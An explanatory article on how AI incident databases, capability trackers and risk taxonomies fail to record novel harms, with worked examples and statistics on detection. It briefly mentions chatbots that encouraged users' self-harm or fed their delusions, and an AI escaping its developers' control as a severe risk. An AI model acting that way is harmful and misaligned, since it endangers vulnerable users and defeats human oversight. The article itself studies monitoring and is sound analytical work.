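# How AI risk monitoring misses harms and capabilities that fit no existing category

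## What does it mean to miss a new kind of event?

AI risk monitoring tracks the harm that AI systems do, the abilities they have and the dangers they may pose later. Companies, governments, universities and volunteers all take part, and nearly all of them use people or software to sort each new observation into a list of categories drawn up in advance. Sorting lets analysts count events and compare one year with another. But an event of a kind that the list's writers did not anticipate fits no category, so monitors may leave it out of the record or file it under a name that hides what happened.

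### Three kinds of monitoring system

An incident database records events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. One large public example is the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on press reports. Its numbering had reached Incident 1697 by September 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 incidents that the database added from May through July.

A capability tracker tests AI models at intervals for a listed set of abilities, often with thresholds that trigger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, two thresholds, High and Critical, require a response, and the company commits not to deploy a model that poses a risk of severe harm until it has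 built sufficient safeguards. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Governments also run trackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 of the most advanced systems.

A risk registry is a structured list of possible harms, whether or not they have happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository holds more than 1,700 risks, which its staff extracted from 65 published frameworks and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries, according to the project's *Repository Update* (2025).

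### From scope to alert

All three kinds of system follow much the same steps. The people who run one first set its scope, by defining "incident" for a database or, for OpenAI's tracker, by choosing three areas. Editors then gather news reports and public submissions, testers run models through tasks, and registry staff search published documents. They classify what they have collected using a taxonomy, which is a set of defined categories. They count the incidents in a category or compare a test score with a threshold, and someone raises an alert if the count or score warrants it.

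The last step does work when the system's designers anticipated the danger. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company cited this as one reason for urgent work on its safeguards. A registry has no real equivalent of this step, and the closest thing at MIT is a ranking of risks by 272 experts.

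In drug safety, a signal is a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not yet prove a cause. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines it as information suggesting a new, possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, such as a change in its frequency or severity. The definition covers two different discoveries, and only the new link concerns novelty.

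### New kinds, new cases and rising numbers

Two entries in Atherton's list describe criminals who used AI to imitate a daughter's voice, once to extort money from a man in Washington and once to defraud a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area. The later case was a new instance of a known kind of event, and a rise in the number of such frauds would be a change in frequency. A novel category, by contrast, is a kind of event that no category in the monitoring system describes. Novelty in this sense depends on the system, so a harm that is new to an AI database may be familiar to a bank's fraud department.

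Changes in how often events occur get most of the attention, and even these are hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count combines people's readiness to report, the amount of harm per use, and exposure, which is how much people use a system. Dividing the count by exposure gives a rate. For example, they estimate that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged American users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations in which American users turned to chatbots about such thoughts rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to a third.

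The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. The method misses new kinds of harm for a different reason. The analyst begins by filling in a question of the form "among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these harms per year?", and so must name the harm before counting it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

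### Five points of loss

To see where the losses occur, suppose that personal AI assistants have begun to book medical appointments for their owners. Each assistant reserves three or four slots and cancels the spare ones the night before. No assistant malfunctions, and nobody misuses one. But in one city, so many people have an assistant that clinics look fully booked for weeks while their waiting rooms are half empty, and patients who phone for themselves cannot get appointments. Over a year, forty of these patients wait dangerously long, and fifteen of them are harmed. The country has an incident database with categories such as malfunction, misuse, discrimination, medical error and consumer complaints, plus an "other" category for everything else. None of the named categories describes harm from many assistants that all work as intended.

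**The event falls outside the scope.** The database accepts only harm that has occurred. Twenty-five patients waited and recovered, so the database excludes their cases as near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Real definitions differ on this point. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database includes near harms, whereas the definitions used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act are based mainly on harm that has occurred. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although collecting them is a normal part of detection in mature high-risk industries. A capability tracker would not help either, because booking appointments belongs to none of OpenAI's three areas.

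**Nobody reports it.** Nine of the fifteen harmed patients never enter the record. They know only that the clinic was full. The clinic's staff see late cancellations, a familiar nuisance, and the owners of the assistants are content. Automated monitoring does not close this gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that where the effects are diffuse, detection may depend entirely on the people affected. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built from news also favour acute, dramatic events reported in English. Searching can correct for this bias. Atherton worked backwards through local coverage of manipulated election media in Kosovo and recovered a group of incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. But Atherton was looking for a familiar kind of incident,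 and a searcher has no search term for a novel one.

**An editor puts the event in the nearest existing category.** Two of the six remaining reports mention booking software and a patient who was harmed, and an editor files both under malfunction. The decision is reasonable, but this is probably the most damaging of the five losses, because the two reports are counted among hundreds of malfunctions and leave no visible gap.

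**It sits unread in the "other" category.** Another editor, less sure, files one report under "other", which at least records that no category fitted. But "other" also holds incomplete reports and merely odd ones, and nobody has the job of reading through them all. The category can grow very large as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its users would now have to file most incidents as "other".

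**Its cases scatter among several categories.** The last three reports go to discrimination (the patient was old and had no assistant), medical error and consumer complaints. The database's managers investigate whenever a category has five more reports than usual. The six cases together would have been enough, but no category rises by more than two, so no alert follows. Drug regulators know about this problem. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) tells assessors to look for more cases under related medical terms, such as those for different stages of the same reaction. This advice helps only when someone already suspects a link.

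In this example, 34 of the 40 cases were lost before any editor saw them, so a better taxonomy could not have recovered them. A real system may lose cases in different proportions. But better categories and better reporting address different losses, and either can fail because of the losses it doesn't address.

The example also illustrates two measures of a detection method. Suppose an analyst reads through the whole database for anything strange and flags twelve records, four of which belong to the booking problem. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here a third. Recall is the share of real cases that the analyst flagged, here four out of forty, or a tenth. If we counted only the six cases in the database, recall would appear to be two thirds. Nobody can calculate recall for a novel category, because nobody knows the true total. For a known harm, hospital records or a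 survey may supply it.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a question that somebody has asked but nobody can yet answer, while an unknown unknown is one that nobody has thought to ask. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, classes a model's behaviour in a sensitive setting as a known unknown, and the emergence of novel capabilities or unforeseen settings as unknown unknowns.

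*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests of how safely a model behaves) by whether their makers were aware of the risk and whether they understood it. The makers of 170 benchmarks were aware of the risk and understood it. Another 33 benchmarks looked for known unknowns, such as new ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Five dealt with what the paper calls unknown knowns, problems that specialists in another field have documented and safety testers overlook. The last two explored unknown unknowns. In one, researchers had language models write the tests, and in the other they let several models interact and watched what happened. Both turned up unanticipated behaviour, which suggests that searching for unknown unknowns can succeed, though it is rarely tried.

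The border between the classes is less firm than the numbers make it look. Yu and colleagues count emergent behaviour and sudden advances in capability as known unknowns, because researchers expect them in a general way, while Gailmard and colleagues put novel capabilities in the other class. Both choices are defensible, since people can expect surprises without being able to describe any of them. For monitoring, the expectation must be definite enough for somebody to write a category or a test from it, and "unexpected abilities" is too vague for that. The booking problem becomes a known unknown once an investigator asks whether assistants crowd other people out of shared services.

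Some reviewers now ask companies to have a procedure for finding kinds of risk that nobody has specified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for such risks. One company's framework scored zero on this criterion because it mentioned no such testing by the company's staff or by outsiders.

### When the first case is the costly one

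Monitoring that counts reports detects a new harm after it has happened repeatedly. For example, an assessor finds a signal after several patients are reported to have the same reaction. This is tolerable when each case does limited harm. But it is a poor way to learn about severe risks, such as an AI system that helps someone cause mass casualties or that escapes its developers' control, because the first case may do most of the damage. Gailmard and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting for rare and severe harms like these, including unexpected ones that testing before release does not reveal. That can work only if milder cases or near misses come first and somebody recognises them as warnings.

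*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that benchmarks sample particular tasks and may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that determine how a system behaves elsewhere. These gaps in testing create uncertainty about what the system can do, but they do not prove that it has a hidden, dangerous capability.

One objection to spending much effort on this is that most harm comes from known kinds of events. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents in the malicious-use domain of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Atherton also finds that many of the 148 incidents from the summer of 2026 resemble earlier ones. An agency with a small staff might well do more good by counting scams properly than by looking for new kinds of events.

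This seems right as a guide to where most recorded harm lies, but it is weaker as evidence that little is missing, because an event must survive all five losses to appear in the record as something new. Atherton sorts the 148 incidents into ten broad themes, from scams (27) to harms in employment and pricing (5), and warns that these are editorial groupings and do not measure how often harms occur. The theme counts add up to 148, so there is no residual category. We would expect this if nothing new had happened over those months, but also if a few new events had been placed in the nearest theme. Someone would have to reread the original reports without the ten themes in mind to find out which is true.

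## Which events never reach an AI incident database?

Rereading old reports can uncover a new kind of event only if someone collected those reports. Three of the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. All three rely heavily on what others have published, but they gather and screen it differently.

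### How reports arrive

The first collectors for the AI Incident Database ran keyword searches on Google, read the promising links on the first three pages of results, and left out anything hypothetical, academic or without real harm. Today volunteers send in most of the material. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen upon, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. A human editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident or adds to an old one. Much of what the editors see therefore depends on what a fairly small group of people reads.

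The OECD has automated nearly all of this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor keeps only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". A small language model discards events that appear irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and the event is given the most common label. About 1,000 tagged events enter this process each day and roughly ten remain, although the same page also gives a daily average of 30. The system adds articles to an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to count as a separate event. A form for public submissions is still in development.

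The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the damage AI could do to reputations, according to the OECD's catalogue entry for it. It is now a public resource, independent of government and industry, and anyone can submit to it. It also covers algorithms and automation, so a harmful event can qualify even if the software involved isn't considered AI.

### What counts as an incident

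The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event in which an AI system plays a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The OECD requires actual harm to health, to critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. It labels events that could plausibly lead to such harm separately, as hazards. The AIAAIC definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm. The words "sudden" and "becomes public" exclude the many harms that develop slowly or stay secret.

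The AI Incident Database has the most detailed rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions: whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To decide whether the system helped to cause the event, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

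Near harm here usually means that something outside the system prevented an injury. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. This is a reasonable way to avoid recording every safeguard that works. But if a built-in safeguard catches a new type of fault the first nine times and fails on the tenth, the database would have no incident until the tenth and would miss the nine earlier cases that could have served as a warning.

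Applied to the same four events, the three definitions give different answers, some of them debatable:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank employee stops a victim of a voice-cloning scam from sending money | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public |
| A robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually excluded | Arguably a hazard, if the press covers it | Arguably an incident, if it becomes public |
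| Researchers show that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack | Issue | At most a hazard | Not a sudden event, but possibly an issue |
| A credit-scoring model slowly penalises people in certain postcodes | Incident if particular decisions are traceable, otherwise an issue | Incident if it breaches protected rights and the press covers it | Not a sudden event, but possibly an issue |

The editors use the "issue" in the second column for reports that fail the test for an incident but still seem worth keeping. Two years after the database opened, its review queue held a backlog of such reports, and McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second tier for them in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. They took the idea from computer security, where a known software flaw gets its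 own entry whether or not anyone has exploited it.

The main example is a set of at least nine reports about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors had held these back until someone could point to a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy, but would then have faced the objection that human operators might impose the same harms without cameras. Classifying the reports as issues would at least let them enter the database.

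McGregor and colleagues also introduced the variant, a separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A text generator with millions of users can fail thousands of people in much the same way, and no editor could write up each case from scratch. Recording these cases as variants saves work, but an editor who does so has already judged that nothing important about them is new.

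### Harm without a single event

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), database editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and found four recurring difficulties in cataloguing them: unclear timing, constant repetition, harm spread across society, and facts that nobody outside the company, and sometimes nobody inside it, can establish.

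The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why incidents can be hard to date and count. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could not tell when the faulty component had begun to affect decisions, or when the harm ended, since many children had gone into foster care. They also had to choose between one record for the whole affair and one for each family. In that case, the harmed families could be identified. In another, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election, and it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Paeth and colleagues write that the database took a broad view and indexed such cases anyway, though they are perhaps the hardest to analyse.

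The current rules look stricter. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file an aggregate study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. They also tell editors to file a statistical disparity as an issue until someone can identify the specific events behind it. Under these rules, the YouTube case might well be filed as an issue if it arrived today.

The same obstacle would apply to the booking assistants that fill up a city's clinics. A statistician might show that waiting times rose wherever the assistants were popular, which would be good evidence of a new harm. Editors would still classify the harm as an issue rather than an incident, because an incident needs an identifiable episode in which the AI changed the outcome. This rule keeps the list of incidents countable and stops editors from recording every worrying trend as an event. However, it mainly excludes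 harms that are visible only in the aggregate, including many of the new harms that AI could cause by working as intended.

### Failures inside companies

Public incident databases depend on publicly available information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases usually lack sensitive evidence, such as an AI agent's browsing history or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). So even when an incident is recorded, the record may omit the detail that would have shown it to be a new kind of failure.

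A company's internal records are far larger. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI from Microsoft's incident management system, covering June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors also raised false alarms more often for generative AI (11.0%) than for the other services (3.8%).

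Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. These monitors work best on failures also seen in other services, such as slow responses or failed requests. They are less likely to notice that a model has begun to give bad answers, which users often reported instead. The monitors' share of all failures is probably below the 61.7% recorded in the log, since the log cannot include failures that neither people nor monitors noticed.

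The company's hundreds of thousands of incidents far outnumber the 1,700 or so in the AI Incident Database, but this does not show that the public record misses nearly all harm. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues studied closely, about half involved degraded performance and over a third were failed deployments. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary outages, even when thousands of users complain, unless an outage has a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care. But the public cannot find out how many of the company's incidents had such consequences.

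### Events that the press does not cover

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI contributed to it, a record must exist and survive, and someone must pass that record on. The database must pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Losses compound across the filters, so if half of the events reaching each filter passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

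People can take a long time to recognize AI's part in an incident. In October 2024, a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zurich. The AI Incident Database's record of the attack draws on a Swiss news report from September 2026, when the case came to trial. According to the indictment cited in that report, the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. Without the indictment, the attack might not have been linked to AI.

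Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots handled suicidal thoughts badly in 4 million conversations in 2025, but they found only twelve matching records for that year in the AI Incident Database. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts covering many people. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories. Comparing these counts with the 4 million exaggerates how many incidents go unrecorded, because a bad reply is not by itself an incident under the editors' rules. Even so, nobody could have guessed the scale of the problem from twelve records.

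For this reason their framework treats the databases only as a lower bound on harm and looks elsewhere, to surveys and company figures, for its main estimates. The analyst then classifies a harm by two trends, exposure and harm per use:

- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and exposure is rising or flat.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per use is not.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per use is not.
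- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and exposure is falling or flat.

A harm is classified as unclassifiable if the evidence is too poor. The self-harm conversations were classified as mitigating, which had a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were classified as unclassifiable, in part because attackers do not announce their attempts. This method is a sensible way to correct a biased record, but only for harms that already have a name.

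Driverless cars allow a more direct check on press coverage, because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these mandatory reports with the press-based AI Incident Database. Borrowing from epidemiology, they divided the course of a type of harm into six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. They then used the same rules to assign a phase to each month, first from the database and then from the state's reports.

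The two records put the month in the same phase 15.3% of the time. Some agreement would occur by luck, so Abraham and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement, given how often each phase appears in each record. Kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, so the phase according to the press is almost no help in predicting the phase according to the state.

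The study's method, rather than the press, accounts for part of this mismatch. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, whereas California always had at least one collision, so the two could have agreed in at most 39 of the 85 months that the study counts. (Its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so the exact figures deserve some caution.) But the raw monthly counts, which don't involve phases, were also only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for late reporting did not make the correlation statistically significant. Only two of the five abrupt changes in the state's pattern of collisions appeared in the press-based record.

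Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the statistics. They used their knowledge of the industry to read the individual reports, and picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Their claim is plausible, but this is a weak test of it because they already knew the history, and a better test would have used readers who had never heard of Cruise.

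This result is less damning for the detection of new kinds of harm, because one good report can be enough to establish that a kind of event exists. The press missed most collisions and got their timing wrong, but it did report that driverless cars crash. However, driverless cars are about the most favourable case for press coverage, because the companies are famous, the accidents are visible and there is an obvious machine to blame. A new harm with none of these advantages may not be reported at all.

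The phases also start from a named type of incident. Abraham and colleagues suggest that types in the first two phases may need only "passive horizon scanning", so that agencies can save investigators for harms that are growing or entrenched. This uses a small staff efficiently, but every new harm begins in one of those two phases, so it may at first get only passive scanning.

### Is the press more open than a form?

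One argument for press-based collection is that an event can be included without anyone having to choose from a list of harms. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive and accepts or rejects reports by "a growing rule set", which editors can extend when something unusual turns up. Mandatory reporting is usually narrower. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. Their editors would record this as an incident, but a company filling in a collision report would have no reason to mention it, because nothing collided.

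The AI Incident Database includes events that would probably fit no category on a government form. In September 2026 its newest records included an AI note-taker that added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical file, and two American police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track women they were involved with. One of the police cases is based on a television report from October 2022, so editors can also add events that they or their contributors missed at the time.

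This defence seems correct as far as it goes, and it applies better to the AI Incident Database than to the OECD monitor, where an event must first carry an AI tag and then fit one of four kinds of harm, though the fourth, which includes harm to "communities", is broad. The database is open to different kinds of harm, but its editors' five questions set quite demanding requirements for the form of the evidence, and journalists have already selected the events that make a story. A mandatory form, by contrast, covers very little, but companies have to answer it even when they would rather not, including in the many months when no newspaper was interested.

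Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries and prominent companies, and to underrepresent harms that unfold "as ordinary administration". A clinic with no free appointments, for example, looks like ordinary administration, and a local reporter who heard about it would probably write about a shortage of doctors rather than AI.

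## What happens when a new harm is sorted into old categories?

Suppose the local reporter does blame the booking assistants, and an editor accepts the story as an incident. Somebody still has to decide what kind of incident it is. The AI Incident Database leaves this to outside groups, which contribute taxonomies and apply them to its records. Its *List of taxonomies* has three entries: one for harms, one for technical failures, and one that MIT researchers first wrote for possible risks.

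### What the taxonomies classify

The harm taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes tangible from intangible harm. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm, but usually cannot directly see intangible harm, such as a child's distress at a violent video. In CSET's edition for the AI Incident Database, tangible harm means injury or death, financial loss, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Annotators record only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment of people with a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

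The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies the technical causes of AI incidents. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes its three linked sets of labels, which cover what the system was meant to do ("translation"), how its makers built it ("transformer neural network") and why it failed ("distributional bias"). News reports rarely give technical details, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were "potential".

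The MIT scheme has two parts. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents into the seven domains and their subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

The booking problem fits all of these taxonomies badly. CSET's annotators would record physical harm to patients, which would group the case with car crashes. It would fall outside GMF, which Paeth and colleagues note does not suit incidents in which AI causes harm without a technical failure. The nearest MIT subdomain is perhaps "lack of capability or robustness", although every assistant was capable and reliable.

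CSET's annotators do record useful details, including whether several AI systems were interacting. The form they fill out for the AI Incident Database also has a question about access to services such as health care. Both answers would be yes in this case. An analyst who searched for that combination would find the case, but would have to think of it first.

### Who assigns the labels

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. They disagreed most often about intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an annoyance, while others would say it caused emotional distress and was therefore a harm. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions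 reduced such disagreements but did not remove them. The work was also slow, and CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 before it stopped.

GMF annotators start with the system's goal, which is usually clear from the news. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use the methods and failures assigned to them, along with expert knowledge, to label the new case. GMF is the most open of the three because it has no fixed list of labels, so annotators can create one for a new kind of failure. However, looking up earlier incidents may draw annotators towards existing labels, and two annotators may invent different labels for the same failure.

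*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model instead of human annotators. The model reads the reports of an incident, summarises them, lists the harms, and assigns the causal and domain labels. It then rates the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. It also writes a short justification for each decision. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

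The taxonomies differ in what an annotator or model can do when no category fits:

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Who assigns labels | If nothing fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Two people, then reviewers | "Other" in the general framework, but only three kinds of intangible harm in the database edition |
| GMF | Goal, method and technical failure | Expert annotators | Create a new label |
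| MIT causal | Cause, intent and timing | Language model | "Other" |
| MIT domain | Type of risk | Language model | No such option |
| MIT tracker's harm scale | Severity of 13 kinds of harm | Language model | "Negligible" for all 13 |

The harm scale is the most likely to hide a new kind of harm. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a "negligible" rating for a harm type includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An incident whose harm fit none of the 13 types would therefore get the same ratings as one that caused no harm. The model's written summary might still describe the harm, but an analyst who used only the ratings would not see it.

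The model seldom chooses "other" when it is available. Across the 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, it chose "other" for the cause in 8, the timing in 8 and the intent in 12. The named options may suit almost every incident, or the model may choose a named option even when "other" would fit better.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which sorts organisations' responses to incidents, the model and the human annotators had the same instructions to answer "None" if nobody had taken any action and "Other" if the action matched no category. The MIT harm scale lacks this distinction.

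In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), three language models each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 entries, mostly security weaknesses, or marked them as out of scope. The incidents that the models classified differently are a better place to look for new harms than the out-of-scope class, which also holds familiar harms such as biased hiring tools. Models can classify an event differently because it falls between two categories, but vague definitions can also cause this.

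Researchers usually judge a classifier by how well it agrees with people. Mengesha and colleagues had a model and several people decide which incidents matched a question about chatbots. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.81 between the model and a person and 0.68 between two people. They compared only a handful of pairs, so the difference may mean little. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar pilot study, which compared eight models with two expert reviewers.

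Such tests help in deciding whether a model can replace a person who works from the same list, but they are poor at detecting forced fit, where an event is put in a category that does not really describe it. If the list lacks the right category, the person and the model may well choose the same wrong one.

### Twelve reports in six categories

Forced fit does less damage if every case goes into the same category, because that category then grows. Splitting the cases among several categories is worse. Suppose that a new harm leads to 12 reports in a month, and that annotators spread them evenly over six categories, which normally receive 50 reports a month each. Each category gets two extra reports. If reports arrive independently of one another, the typical random variation in a monthly count is about the square root of its average:

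√50 ≈ 7

A category might therefore receive 43 or 57 reports in an ordinary month, so nobody would investigate 52. Combining the six categories does not help, because the new harm would add only 12 reports to a monthly total that averages 300 and varies by about 17. Collecting data for longer helps, but slowly. Over a year, the new harm would add 24 reports to the 600 expected in each category, and the random variation would also be about 24.

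Now suppose the new harm had its own category, in which analysts expected one report a month. The probability of getting 12 or more reports in a month by chance would be less than one in a billion. Even four would be suspicious, since four or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months. If the reports were instead split among six categories, the harm would have to produce about 85 a month to raise each category by twice its usual variation.

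This seems to favour having many narrow categories, but more categories also produce more false alarms. If 100 categories each average one report a month, about two will reach four reports by chance in a typical month. Analysts could avoid most of these by waiting for six reports, and a category with 12 would still stand out. The harder problem is that someone has to think of the right narrow category beforehand.

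The example roughly matches the scale of the OECD monitor, which keeps about ten events a day. The AI Incident Database is much smaller. Atherton counted 108 new incidents from November 2025 through January 2026, or 36 a month across all categories. Twelve similar cases would be a third of a month's additions. An editor who read them all might notice the resemblance without any statistics, but this is less likely at the OECD's volume.

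### Chatbots and delusions

Psychological harm is an odd case because CSET had a category for it, dropped it, and had stopped annotating incidents before the harm became prominent. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy, from 2021, included psychological harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists it for 18 of the 100 incidents that CSET annotated. The most common type, harm to social or political systems, is listed for 19.

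In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. It was one of the earliest widely reported deaths linked to a chatbot. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 505.

Four months after that report, Hoffmann and Frase described CSET's second edition, which no longer recorded psychological harm. They said the three intangible harms they had kept were relatively frequent, mattered to policymakers and were fairly easy to assess with confidence, and that later editions might add psychological harm. Their wish for reliable labels is understandable, because annotators had often disagreed about intangible harms. But the second edition dropped a type of harm that the first had found in almost a fifth of incidents.

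Under the second edition, the Belgian man's death would count as physical harm. A user who developed delusions but suffered no injury would be harder to classify. Hoffmann and Frase mention that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment and therefore to financial loss, so a breakdown might be recorded as a financial loss.

Delusions soon became a separate concern. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in Schizophrenia Bulletin that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. In May 2025, Rolling Stone published accounts of people whose relatives had developed spiritual or grandiose delusions while using ChatGPT.

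The MIT domain taxonomy, first released in 2024, had a possible place for such cases in its subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional dependence on AI. But if a chatbot agrees with a user who believes that his neighbours are spying on him, a classifier could also reasonably file the case under "false or misleading information", under "exposure to toxic content", which includes harmful advice, or under "lack of capability or robustness". Similar cases could easily end up spread across all four subdomains. Five domains account for 948 of the 988 incidents on the MIT page. That leaves about 40 for the other two combined, the domain that contains overreliance and the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms.

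At first, the tracker's harm scale had no category for psychological harm. In April 2025 Mylius listed ten categories based on CSET's, from physical harm to privacy infringement. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) update of 23 June introduced a simpler severity scale, from 1 to 5. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* used this scale but still had ten categories. The tracker's staff have since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, bringing the total to 13. They give no date for the change, but it must have come at least two years after the Belgian report.

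By the end of 2025, the OECD monitor could also label such harm directly. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), dated 28 December, has the harm types "Physical (death)" and "Psychological". This single entry covers cases of psychosis, several suicides and a murder.

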